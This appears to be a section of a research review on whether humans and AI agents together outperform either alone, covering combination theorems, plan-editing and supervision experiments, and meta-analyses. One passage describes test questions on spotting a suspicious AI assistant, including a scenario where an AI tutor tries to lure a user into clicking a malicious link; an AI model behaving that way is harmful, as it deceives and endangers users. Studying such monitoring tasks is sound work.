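The general proof works the same way. If a rule sometimes goes against a particular judge, we can construct a situation in which doing so is a mistake, so the rule does worse than that judge and no better than the others. If the rule sometimes goes against each judge, there is one such situation for each of them, and "gluing" these situations together produces one in which the rule does worse than every judge.

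The exception for certainty suggests dividing the work so that one party normally decides and the other overrides only when certain of a mistake. Being 95% confident is not enough, because a judge who is right in 95% of all the cases where they say 95% may be right much less often in those where the other party disagrees. In the example, the person is right on 78% of the plans for which they say 78%, but on none of those that the AI also doubts.

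The theorem shows that no rule of this kind is safe in every situation, not that teams usually do worse than their members. It also assumes that performance is measured by counting right and wrong answers. If performance is measured by the squared error of a probability, averaging the judges' probabilities does at least as well as the least accurate judge. A reviewer who reads a plan also has more information than two probabilities. According to Peng and colleagues, other methods of combining judgments can succeed if the judges err independently or if someone has learned from past cases how their errors relate.

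### Relying on each where it is better

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, show how much a team can gain from knowing which member is better at which cases. They compare the team with whichever member, the person or the AI, does better on average, which is the full standard of complementary performance. Their model divides cases into types and gives each member an average loss on each type. The team's loss is a weighted average of the two members' losses, with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 on the person's.

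The team cannot beat both members if neither member's loss varies between types, if one member is at least as good as the other on every type, or if the weight is the same for all types. Donahue and colleagues give an example in which doctors and an AI grade the severity of a disease. The loss is the average number of grades by which they are wrong, and each type makes up half of the cases:

| | Doctor alone | AI alone | Weight on the doctor | Team |
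|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type of case | 1.15 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.44 |
| Second type of case | 0.35 | 0.80 | 75% | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.45 |

The team beats the AI because it relies more on the doctor where the doctor is better. If the two weights were swapped, the team's loss would be 0.80, worse than that of the doctor or the AI alone.

If the AI has the lower average loss, the team achieves complementary performance exactly when

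$$(H-A)\,\mathbb{E}[w] \;<\; \mathrm{Cov}(w,\ \delta_a-\delta_h)$$

Here $H$ and $A$ are the average losses of the human and the AI, and $\mathbb{E}[w]$ is the average weight on the human. The terms $\delta_a$ and $\delta_h$ measure how much worse than usual the AI and the human do on a given type. The left side is the added loss from relying on the member who is worse on average. The covariance on the right measures how much the team shifts its reliance towards the human when the AI is unusually weak compared with the human. In the example, the left side is 0.125 and the right side is 0.175, so the team's average loss is 0.05 lower than the AI's.

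The break-even formula follows the same logic. If the weight is 1 when a reviewer replaces the agent's answer and 0 otherwise, the team's advantage is the number of errors the reviewer repairs minus the number of correct answers the reviewer damages, divided by the total number of cases. This is again $e\,r - (1-e)\,h$.

A person and an AI can find the same cases difficult and still achieve complementary performance. In another example, the doctor's losses on the two types are 1.48 and 0.02 and the AI's are 0.53 and 0.47, so both do worse on the first type. With the same weights, the team's average loss is again 0.45. Complementary performance depends on the gap between their losses varying enough across types and on the team knowing which of them does better on each.

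A team that beats both its members on average can still do worse than the person on some types of case. On the second type in the table, the doctor alone has a loss of 0.35 and the team 0.46. Donahue and colleagues prove that such a team cannot improve on the person for every type. If the types correspond to groups of patients, at least one group will do no better, or do worse, than with a doctor alone.

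In the flight example, the user should rely on their own judgment for the date and cabin, and on the agent's for the flight number. Users will find it harder to decide when to rely on the agent if its weak points are not obvious or change with each new model.

### Errors on the same cases

The more the members of a team tend to make the same errors, the less they can gain by working together. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) measured this by having 145 people and five image-recognition programs classify distorted photographs of animals, vehicles and household objects. A statistical model then combined the answers and confidence ratings of two people, two programs, or one of each.

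The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a program, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two programs. Let $s_H$ and $s_M$ be how strongly the person's and the machine's judgments separate the right label from the wrong ones, a measure similar to $d'$. If their correlation is $\rho$, the strength of the pair is

$$s_{HM} = \sqrt{\frac{s_H^2 + s_M^2 - 2\rho\, s_H s_M}{1-\rho^2}}$$

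A pair of equally strong members is 20% stronger than either member alone when their correlation is 0.4, but only 8% stronger when it is 0.7.

Steyvers and colleagues compare the mixed pair with two people and with two programs. Comparing it with two programs is a better test of whether the best possible result requires a person than comparing it with one. The mixed pair did best only when its members were about equally accurate. By the formula, the program's signal must be between about 0.8 and 1.4 times as strong as the person's, given the correlations they used to draw this range. Below that range two people do better, and above it two programs do.

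Pairing a person with a program could therefore work better than pairing two people or two programs, even when the added partner was less accurate than a second person or program would have been. But the statistical model that combined each pair's answers had learned from earlier images with known labels. People who combine the answers themselves may not do as well.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) examines a method in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person decides if they disagree. In its simulations, the method could beat both a majority vote of people and the AI alone when correlation was high between people and low between people and the AI. This was true even in some cases where the AI was less accurate than the people. With the correlations reversed, which the paper describes as very unlikely, the method never beat both.

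These methods require some knowledge of how good each member is. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder consider a person who doesn't know exactly how good the AI is. The person and the AI each make a noisy estimate of a true value $\theta$. The person wants a way to use the AI's estimate that does at least as well as their own estimate alone for every level of AI quality they consider possible, and better for at least one. It doesn't have to do better than the AI alone.

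If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, and the AI's estimate is at least somewhat related to the truth, such a method always exists. If the errors are positively correlated, there is a strictly better method for the whole range exactly when

$$\gamma < \delta \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H \mid \theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H)}$$

where $\phi_H$ is the person's estimate, $\gamma$ is the highest covariance between the two parties' errors that the person considers possible, and $\delta$ is the lowest possible covariance between the AI's estimate and the truth. The fraction is the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is just noise. If it is a quarter, $\gamma$ must be less than a quarter of $\delta$. For a more accurate person the fraction is smaller, so even a little shared error can rule out a guaranteed improvement.

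In this method, the person subtracts the part of the AI's estimate that they could have predicted from their own, then moves their estimate slightly in the direction of the remainder. This would help whenever the remainder carried any information about the truth, if the AI's quality were known. But when its quality is uncertain, errors that the person and the AI share make it hard to tell whether the remainder points towards the truth or away from it.

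The same mathematical condition applies whichever party is human. When someone knows an agent's track record but not the reviewer's, the agent's estimate is the starting point and the reviewer's is the uncertain addition.

The paper also compares the errors in human forecasts with those in GPT-5's. The correlation was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events and data, and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. Any two forecasters' errors would be somewhat correlated, because an event nobody could have foreseen makes both wrong. A reviewer who can check a plan against a calendar is in a better position than a forecaster, so the correlation may well be lower for plans.

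Byun and Wilder tried to reduce the correlation by changing the prompt, for example by asking the model to correct likely human errors or to reason differently from people. Only one combination of prompt and task made the correlation negative. Asking for contrarian reasoning about the survey experiments lowered it from 0.22 to −0.34. The contrarian forecasts were less accurate than the ordinary ones, but combining them with the human forecasts reduced squared error by 6.5%, compared with 2.7% for the ordinary forecasts.

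## What happened when people edited and supervised an agent's plans?

Review improves results only if it repairs more errors than it causes. He and colleagues, who call LLM agents "never perfect", observed both repairs and new errors when they gave 248 people the same six everyday tasks and an agent to carry them out. Some participants only watched, while others edited the agent's plan, supervised its actions, or did both. The agent succeeded on 54% of tasks when people only watched and 56% when they both edited and supervised, a difference that chance could easily explain. Success on individual tasks changed much more, rising on some and falling on others.

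### The tasks and their plans

The tasks came from UltraTool, a set of planning problems for LLM agents. The researchers chose three tasks where the agent's plan was correct and three where it was flawed. Everyone started from the same plan for a given task.

| Task | Starting plan | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Currency: buy 10,000 euros, then sell 5,000 dollars | Flawed | One step contains both transactions, and the agent carries out only the first |
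| Credit card: check the debt, repay 12,000 dollars, check upcoming bills | Flawed | No step looks up the full card number |
| TV repair: book a repair and report the reservation number | Flawed | The last step matches none of the agent's tools |
| Alarm: 7:30 every weekday morning, but 8:00 in the evening on Thursday | Correct | Usually nothing |
| Flight: London to Amsterdam and back | Correct | Usually nothing |
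| Trip: a week in Japan with seven sights and cheap hotels | Correct | The agent tends to pick an itinerary that conflicts with the request |

The currency plan fails because the agent turned each main step of a plan into exactly one action. Step 2 includes both the purchase and the sale, so the agent buys the euros and never sells the dollars. A reader with common sense would find nothing missing, since the plan lists both transactions. To repair it, participants had to remember the one-action rule from the tutorial and split the step.

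In a small pilot, people rated the currency, credit card and repair tasks as riskier than the other three. The tasks rated riskier were also the ones with flawed plans, so the experiment can't separate the effect of risk from the effect of a bad plan.

### What participants could do

Participants who edited plans could rewrite, add, delete or split steps, and could look up which tools the agent had. Nobody could change a plan once execution had begun.

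Participants who supervised execution saw each action before the agent took it. They could let it proceed, explain what was wrong and get a new proposal, or choose the tool and fill in the details themselves. They could also ask the agent to retry a step after seeing its result, but they could not add steps.

Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Of the 124 supervisors, 114 corrected or overrode the agent at least once. Supervisors specified an action themselves 445 times and gave written feedback 254 times.

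The researchers graded every plan from 1 to 5. A plan with two actions in one step got a 2, a plan with missing or wrong details got a 4, and a complete plan got a 5. They gave execution a strict score, which requires the same sequence of actions as a reference solution, and a lenient score, which also accepts harmless extra actions such as a second flight search. The success rates below use the lenient score.

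### Gains on some tasks, losses on others

| Task | Watching only | Supervising only | Editing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flight | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Each group had 60 to 64 people, and a participant's success rate typically differed from the average by about 18 percentage points. The difference between two groups' averages therefore has a margin of error of about six points. Only three effects on individual tasks were statistically significant. Editing helped on the currency task but hurt on the alarm task, and supervising helped on the trip task.

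The group that only watched had the highest strict score, at 53% compared with 46% to 48% for the others. Much of that gap reflects acceptable results reached by a different route. On the TV repair, for example, supervising an unedited plan cut the strict score from 44% to 12% but hardly changed the lenient one.

He and colleagues expected editing and supervising each to raise success and to make people better at judging when to trust the agent. The results supported none of these four hypotheses.

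### Repair and damage

The four groups consisted of different people, so the table shows only the net effect of repairs and damage. But where the agent alone almost always fails, there is hardly anything to damage, and where it almost always succeeds, there is hardly anything to repair. Four of the tasks are close enough to these extremes to give a rough estimate of one rate each:

| Task | Rate | Editing only | Supervising only |
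|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | Repair | 10% | 0% |
| Trip | Repair | 0–3% | 18–24% |
| Alarm | Damage | 21–26% | 6–12% |
| Flight | Damage | 6–8% | 7–9% |

The figures are ranges because the other rate is unknown. With about 60 people in each group, one participant changes a success rate by 1.6 points, so the smaller figures could easily be due to chance.

Editing and supervising fixed different errors. Editors could split the step that caused the error in the currency order, but they couldn't prevent the agent from later choosing the wrong itinerary despite having a correct plan. Supervisors could override the itinerary but couldn't add the missing currency sale.

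Editing should help overall only if the agent's error rate is above roughly 40% to 70%, based on the repair rate on the currency task and the damage rates on the alarm and flight tasks. For supervision, the repair rate on the trip task gives a threshold of roughly 20% to 40%. Both estimates are rough because they mix rates from different tasks. The agent alone failed 46% of the time, so supervision should have helped overall. It didn't, partly because supervisors couldn't fix any of the agent's errors on the currency task.

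After the agent had finished the currency order, 44% of the supervisors working with an unedited plan said, correctly, that they didn't trust the outcome, yet none of them got both transactions done. Even among people who could edit the plan, only 10% to 13% got the order right. People apparently found the flaw much easier to see once a transaction was missing, but by then they could no longer change the plan. One participant suggested working in a loop instead: "plan, test, observe, back to planning".

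### How good plans got worse

Editing lowered the average plan grade from 3.8 to 3.6 in one group and 3.7 in the other. The grade rose only on the currency task, from 2.0 to 2.3 and 2.4 in the two groups. It fell on all three tasks that started with a perfect plan, where the grade could not go any higher.

Participants deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times. Yet only the TV repair plan needed a deletion, while the credit card plan needed an extra step and the currency plan needed a split. The researchers don't report how much of the damage came from deletions, but some participants complained that the plans were far too detailed. They may have removed steps that looked redundant but that the agent needed to fill in a time or a date.

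The true damage rate may have been higher, because the researchers excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans out of six. Excluding careless participants is reasonable in an experiment, but some of an agent's real users will be careless too.

### Trust, workload and confidence

Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome. In the two groups that couldn't edit plans, an average of 87% trusted the three flawed plans, the same as for the three correct ones. Judging by these answers, people could not tell the flawed plans from the correct ones.

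The study counted trust as calibrated when a participant trusted a perfect plan or distrusted an imperfect one. The average score was about 50% in all four groups, which is what someone would get by trusting all six original plans. Editing made no difference overall but lowered the score on the alarm task.

This measure is imperfect because people were asked about the outcome, but their answers were scored against the plan's grade. On the credit card task, the agent succeeded 78% of the time when people only watched, so those who trusted its flawed plan were usually right about the outcome, but their trust counted as a mistake. On the trip task, trusting the perfect plan counted as correct even though the agent nearly always failed.

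People were somewhat better at judging finished results. Those who only watched scored 66% on calibrated trust in the execution, compared with the 54% they would have scored by trusting everything. Supervisors scored about the same, so checking every action didn't make them better at judging the outcome.

These participants accepted most of the flawed plans they saw, although He et al. had suggested that people might check the model's plans, as programs do in Kambhampati et al.'s LLM-Modulo design.

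People who knew LLMs better tended to trust the agent more, but they didn't succeed more often. People with more experience of automated assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the execution had succeeded.

Editing plans made the work more mentally demanding, rushed and frustrating, and supervising execution took more effort. Editing also lowered people's confidence in the plan, and supervising lowered their confidence in the execution. Participants who only watched were the most confident, although their agent failed almost half the time. The drop in confidence may therefore have been an improvement, but it did not help people judge when to trust the agent.

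### When a good plan fails

Plan quality mattered a lot at the low end of the scale. Plans graded 1 or 2 succeeded 1.8% of the time, compared with 59% for those graded 3 or 4 and 67% for those graded 5. The small gap between the last two groups suggests that a perfect plan was far from enough for success.

Across all groups, participants ended up with a perfect plan 717 times, and the agent still failed in 235 of those cases. In 49% of the failures, the agent chose the right tools but got at least one detail wrong. In 48%, it failed to produce a valid action at some step. It chose the wrong tool in 3%.

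Most of these failures seem to come from the trip task. In the two groups that could not edit plans, the reported success rates imply about 125 failures under a perfect plan, about 108 of them on that task. The agent usually chose the first itinerary when only the second matched the request. The plan's second step was to show the itineraries to the user and ask for a choice, but under automatic execution the agent made the choice itself. So supervision helped most at a point where the plan already called for a person, though more than three quarters of supervised trips still failed.

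### Does supervising help more consistently than editing?

He and colleagues conclude that involvement in execution brings more consistent benefits than involvement in planning. Their analysis of supervision left out every case in which a participant had made the plan worse. The table shows how many percentage points supervision added to the success rate, with and without those cases:

| Task | Unedited plans | Edited plans, all cases | Edited plans, worsened ones dropped |
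|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 0 | +3 | +4 |
| Credit card | −6 | +9 | +9 |
| TV repair | −2 | +16 | +11 |
| Alarm | −6 | +7 | −6 |
| Flight | −7 | −2 | −2 |
| Trip | +17 | +19 | +19 |
| Average | −1 | +9 | +8 |

Dropping the worsened plans is defensible if the question is whether supervision helps once a plan is at least as good as the original. But it removes cases in which a supervisor might have fixed a worsened plan. And because people chose their own edits, the remaining cases may no longer be comparable between groups.

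The average gain on edited plans is about the same whether or not the worsened plans are included, so the conclusion doesn't depend on this choice. The exception is the alarm task, where supervision seems to have raised success by 7 points with all cases included but lowered it by 6 without the worsened plans. The supervised group had better alarm plans before execution began, with an average grade of 4.8 compared with 4.3, so the apparent gain probably came from the plans. Supervising may have taught people to write better plans for later tasks, or the difference may be chance.

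Averaged over edited and unedited plans, supervision added about 4 points and editing took away about 2, so the researchers are right in that sense. But supervision raised average success only in the groups that had also edited plans. On unedited plans, it helped with one task out of six, and excluding the trip task, it lowered average success from 63% to 59%. It is more accurate to say that supervision helped a lot when the agent made a visible wrong choice that a person could override, and otherwise made little difference or did slight harm.

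*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide for developers, cites the study in recommending automatic planning with user-involved execution for many critical systems. According to the guide, users are effective at catching errors in specific actions, particularly on riskier or more complex tasks. But in the study, the group with this arrangement ("supervising only") succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 54% for no involvement, and did no better than no involvement on any of the three tasks that people considered riskier. There may be other good reasons for the recommendation, such as preventing irreversible actions, but this experiment does not show that the arrangement improves success.

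The evidence for planning together is no stronger. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent that waits for the user to accept its plan before acting. The paper presents the benefits as hypotheses: users may be better planners in some domains, and effort spent on the plan may reduce the need for monitoring later. In the experiment by He and colleagues, users as a group made the plans slightly worse. The study doesn't report whether editing a plan reduced later monitoring.

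### How far the results apply

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a weak model by current standards, and acted in a simulation with no real money or bookings. The participants were crowd workers aged 18 to 50. They earned a bonus of five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result, which gave them little incentive to read a plan closely. Someone exchanging 10,000 euros of their own money would probably be more careful.

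Participants were also carrying out other people's tasks, and all they knew about each task came from the same description the agent had. Real users know preferences they haven't stated, so the experiment may understate how much users can fix.

The average results depend on the choice of tasks. The researchers selected the plans so that half were flawed. Editing would have looked worse with more tasks like the alarm and better with more like the currency order. Six plans are also too few to estimate how people would do on flawed plans in general.

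The two-point lead of the group that both edited and supervised doesn't show complementary performance, because the study had no human-only group. Many people can set an alarm or buy euros without help, so people working alone might have done just as well.

### Later systems and newer models

More recent studies let people change the plan after execution has begun, although none repeats the four-group design. *PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that operates desktop software and keeps its plan on screen. Users can edit the remaining steps, give instructions or mark the relevant spot on a screenshot, and the agent keeps the work it has already done. Working alone, the agent failed to fully complete 26 of 38 difficult tasks. When it repeated those 26 with expert guidance, it completed 17 fully and 6 partly, with about two interventions per task.

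The 65% repair rate is far higher than any in the 2025 experiment, and being able to revise the plan probably helped. But experts guided the agent, and some of the tasks might have succeeded on a second attempt without help. Venkatesan and colleagues also repeated only the failed tasks, so they couldn't measure whether human involvement would have caused failures in tasks the agent had completed successfully.

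He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, gave 13 people at an industrial research lab plans that could contain errors. GPT-4o was the planner, and participants could run a plan, inspect the results, revise it and run it again. With basic editing tools, they got 37 of 52 answers right. With additional tools, such as having the model split a step or rewrite a selected part, they got 33 right. The difference is too small to mean much, and the study had no agent-only group, so we can't tell how much the people contributed. Ten of the 13 preferred to clean up the plan before running anything. As the sessions went on, participants grew tired and began accepting plausible results without checking them, even though most had said they usually verify LLM output.

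The same paper measured how often different models write faulty plans on 200 multi-step questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the system could not read. GPT-4o-mini produced 28 faulty plans and GPT-5-mini only 5. An editor who repaired all five of GPT-5-mini's faulty plans would still do more harm than good if they spoiled more than 5 (2.6%) of the other 195. On the alarm task in the 2025 experiment, editing alone spoiled at least 21% of the results that would have been correct.

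## Do humans and AI together beat the better of the two?

The study by He and colleagues had no human-only group, but many other experiments have measured people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two. Several of the exceptions involve agents.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments. The search covered studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. Of 5,126 papers, 74 met the criteria, mainly that a paper had to report the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. These papers described 106 experiments, which gave 370 comparisons because some had several conditions or measures.

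The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy or quality, so the researchers divided each difference in performance by the standard deviation of the scores to get an effect size called Hedges' g. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 in favor of using AI means that the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people working alone.

| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
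|---|---|---|
| Together, against the human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – human stronger alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People chose from a fixed set of options in decision tasks and produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, in creation tasks. About 85% of the comparisons involved decisions, so the negative average mostly describes those. Only 34 comparisons involved creation, so the gain in creation tasks could be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Supervising an agent involves both, because writing a plan is a creation task and approving one is a decision task.

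Whether people or the AI did better alone made a bigger difference. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a study that used the same design for several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone were right 55% of the time on the reviews and 81% on the birds. With the AI's help, they scored 69% on the reviews, below the AI alone, and 90% on the birds, above either alone.

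Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. There may also be a simpler reason. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Someone worse than the AI who follows it only some of the time will usually score between their own level and the AI's. Someone better than the AI starts from the higher score and can improve on it only by spotting cases where the AI is right and they are wrong. The seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed showed the same split.

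The averages are a poor guide to any particular system, because 98% of the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. The comparison is also slightly biased against teams. Whichever member scores better in an experiment probably had some luck, so the baseline tends to be a little too high, especially when the human and the AI score similarly. The literature search ended in June 2023, so the analysis predates current LLM agents.

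### Newer AI, same result

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. This time AI agents found the papers, screened them and extracted the numbers. The October 2026 results cover 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But only 54 of the experiments also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduced the gap to 0.20.

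The automated method adds some uncertainty. When a model from another company checked samples of 30 papers, its judgments matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the inclusion decisions, and it found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers' own checks were equally small. Experiments that test the AI alone may also differ from the rest. Still, two sets of studies that barely overlap found results in the same direction, and the early result is hard to attribute only to weak AI.

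Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments assigned subtasks in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was not statistically significant.

### Choosing between two answers

If people and AI fail on different cases, a program could in principle pick the right answer from whichever of them has it. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried this on questions that required expert knowledge, fact-finding, reading long texts or judging whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The experiment worked like this:

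1. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and its most common answer counted.
2. At least three people answered the same question, and their majority answer counted. In all, 420 people took part.
3. Both sides stated how confident they were. The researchers adjusted these figures to match how often each side was actually right.
4. A program used the AI's answer unless its confidence was low enough, or low enough compared with the people's confidence, to switch to theirs.

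The researchers set the thresholds on 40% of the questions and tested them on the other 952. The AI alone got 68.9% right and the people got 49.9%. The best routing rules got 69.3%, or four more questions than the AI alone, three of them from a set of fact-finding questions. The researchers estimate that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect this small, so it neither establishes a gain nor rules one out.

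People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the questions. Combined with the overall scores, this gives approximately the following picture:

| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 41% | 28% |
| **AI wrong** | 9% | 22% |

A program that always picked the right answer when either the people or the AI had it would have scored about 78%, so there was a fair amount to gain. But when only one side was right, it was the AI about three times out of four, so the program needed evidence strong enough to outweigh those odds before it could safely switch to the people's answer.

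The AI's confidence alone didn't show whether the AI or people were more likely to be right, which is what routing depends on. On the questions about suspicious assistants, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Low confidence also tends to mark questions that are difficult for everyone. On the 122 test questions where the AI was least confident, it got 37.7% right, while the majority answer among people was right on only 35.2%.

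The kind of question might be a better guide to whether a person or the AI should handle it. In one set of conversations, people noticed attempts at social manipulation that the AI missed, such as coaxing someone to find a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed technical threats that people missed, such as suspicious links. Xu and colleagues suggest dividing the work this way, though they found the pattern after the fact and in only a few cases.

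They also tried helping people with the same low-confidence questions by showing them the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. The gain came mainly from questions that the AI had answered correctly:

| | People unaided | People shown two answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
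| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The rise in the second row could be due to chance, so people mostly moved towards the AI. That is useful if the aim is to help people, but it adds little to what the AI can do alone. Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance, which is plausible, but the AI's suggestions did not make people less accurate on the questions it got wrong.

Another method had the AI break each question into subtasks and pass the ones it was unsure of to people. This division of labour did worse than leaving people unaided, with 26.3% of individual answers correct. Dividing the work can only help if the subtasks together cover the original question, and in one case they did not. There, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The ten subtasks were about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away,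 and none was about whether the tutor was suspicious. The method got all 17 test questions about suspicious assistants wrong.

The participants were not experts. They were allowed to use the internet and other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI exclusively, so the "people alone" in this study may have had some help from AI.

### Experiments with agents

Teams of people and agents have had better results. Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Gym*, let people and agents work in a shared document or notebook and message each other. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CowPilot*, tested a browser extension in which the agent shows its next action for up to five seconds and then takes it unless the user objects. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, had people play a game in which they decided how much stock to order. The designs differ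 in ways that affect what the results can show:

| | Shao and colleagues | Huq and colleagues | Baek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Planning trips, writing the related-work section of a paper, analysing data tables | 27 tasks on websites | Ordering stock of three fashion products |
| Model | GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 3 Flash in the main results |
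| Human | GPT-4o playing a user in one part, real users in another | Three of the researchers | 69 people in a classroom |
| What only the human knew | Hidden notes for the simulated user; real users' own preferences and expertise | No extra information about the task | Little beyond a photo of the product |
| Human-only baseline | No | Yes | People who saw a formula's recommendation but had no LLM |

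Two of the three therefore allow a comparison between the human-AI team and the better of the human or the AI alone. Each score for stock orders is the profit earned as a share of the profit from meeting all demand with no stock left over.

| Experiment | People alone | AI alone | Together | Gain over AI alone (points) | Gain over the better (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web tasks, GPT-4o | 89% | 48% | 95% | +47 | +6 |
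| Web tasks, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 4% | 81% | +77 | −8 |
| Stock orders | 46.6% | 48.2% | 53.4% | +5 | +5 |
| Varied questions, routed by confidence | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | +0.4 | +0.4 |

The second row shows how much the baseline matters. The team using the small Llama model had the largest improvement in the table over the agent alone, but the same people did better without the model. A study that reports only the improvement over an agent, as Shao and colleagues' does, can't show whether the people would have done better alone.

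### Relative skill

The GPT-4o web agent failed on about half the tasks, leaving many errors that its supervisors could repair, since they could do almost all the tasks unaided. If they never spoiled a task that the agent would have completed, they must have repaired about 90% of its failures. That is far above the repair rates in He and colleagues' study, but the supervisors here were researchers who could take over at any point and then hand control back.

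The 6-point gain over people alone is weaker evidence. If each of the three researchers did all 27 tasks, the gain is about five attempts out of 81. The researchers also knew the system well, and a task could count as a success if the agent reported one and the user didn't disagree. The reduction in work is more convincing, since people took 9.9 steps per task on their own but only 1.1 with the agent. That reduction would make the team worthwhile even if it were only as accurate as people alone.

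With Llama 3.1 8B, people took 4.2 steps per task, and the agent took 4.8. An agent that succeeds 4% of the time takes few useful actions, and correcting it seems to have made the team fail some tasks that people would have completed alone. People who are better than the AI may therefore not gain from working with it if it is too weak to help.

In the stock game, people and the agent were about equally good. A conventional formula recommended an order based on past demand, and the LLM agent could override it using the product description and the date. In the version that worked best, people saw both recommendations and the agent's reasoning before making the final decision. They earned more than the agent alone and more than people who had only the formula. People with the formula were probably harder to beat than unaided people would have been. In another version, the agent placed the orders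 and people could only give it advice every four rounds. This version scored 46.4%, no better than the agent alone.

People contributed abilities that the agent also had. For one of the products, each order had a 25% chance of never arriving, but the game kept counting lost orders as stock in transit, so the formula recommended too little. The agent could work this out but did not always do so, and when it didn't, people ordered more than it suggested. They also adjusted blazer orders for the season. Baek and colleagues conclude that people and LLMs reason about such problems in similar ways but make somewhat different mistakes. This fits the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that a person and a program make the best pair when they are about equally accurate and their errors are not too alike.

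An average gain like this one doesn't prove that anyone did better with the AI than both they and the AI could do alone. Weak players might simply copy the agent, while strong players ignore it. The average would then beat both baselines, although no individual had beaten the better of the two. Each participant played each product in only one version of the game, so the researchers could not check this directly. Instead they proved a lower bound on the share of people who must have gained, given the scores of the different groups:

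$$P(\text{gain}) \ \ge\ \max_t \bigl[F_a(t) - F_b(t)\bigr]$$

Here $F_b(t)$ is the share of people with the agent who scored $t$ or less. $F_a(t)$ is the same share for people without it, after raising any score below the agent's to the agent's level. If $F_a(50)$ is 70% and $F_b(50)$ is 40%, then at least 30% of people must score higher with the agent than either they or the agent would alone.

The estimates for the three products were 60%, 30% and 36%. They are less reliable than they appear because the largest gap between two samples is almost never zero. With about 20 people in each group, two groups with identical distributions could produce an average estimate of up to nearly 20% by chance. The average individual gain was clearly positive for only one product. For that product, there is reasonable evidence that some people did better with the agent than either they or the agent could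 alone, but there is little evidence of this for the other two.

### Private information

In Shao and colleagues' study, real users preferred the best collaborative agents' results to those of fully autonomous agents in 86% of comparisons for trip planning, 74% for data analysis and 66% for related-work sections. One likely reason is that the collaborative agents could ask users about preferences missing from their requests.

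In the simulated part of the study, GPT-4o played the user and received notes about each task that the agent did not have. No person took part, so any improvement shows the value of the notes and of the conversation that passed them on, not of human judgment. The agent might have done just as well alone if it had received the same notes with the original request.

Even with the notes, GPT-4o completed fewer travel plans within the step limit when it used the simpler of two collaborative designs. The share fell from 87% to 75%, though the average quality of completed plans rose from 0.59 to 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. If unfinished plans count as zero, the average fell from 0.52 to 0.48. On data analysis, the same design lowered both the completion rate and the quality of completed work. Communication failures occurred in 65% of the sessions with real users.

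Private information can therefore make a person valuable to an agent that is better at everything else. The meta-analyses probably capture little of this benefit. The 2024 meta-analysis required separate scores for the human and the AI working alone, so it left out tasks that one of them could not do alone. An agent can't reliably satisfy a preference it hasn't been told. Xu and colleagues' questions had fixed answers, so people could help only by knowing more or judging better than an AI that usually outperformed them.

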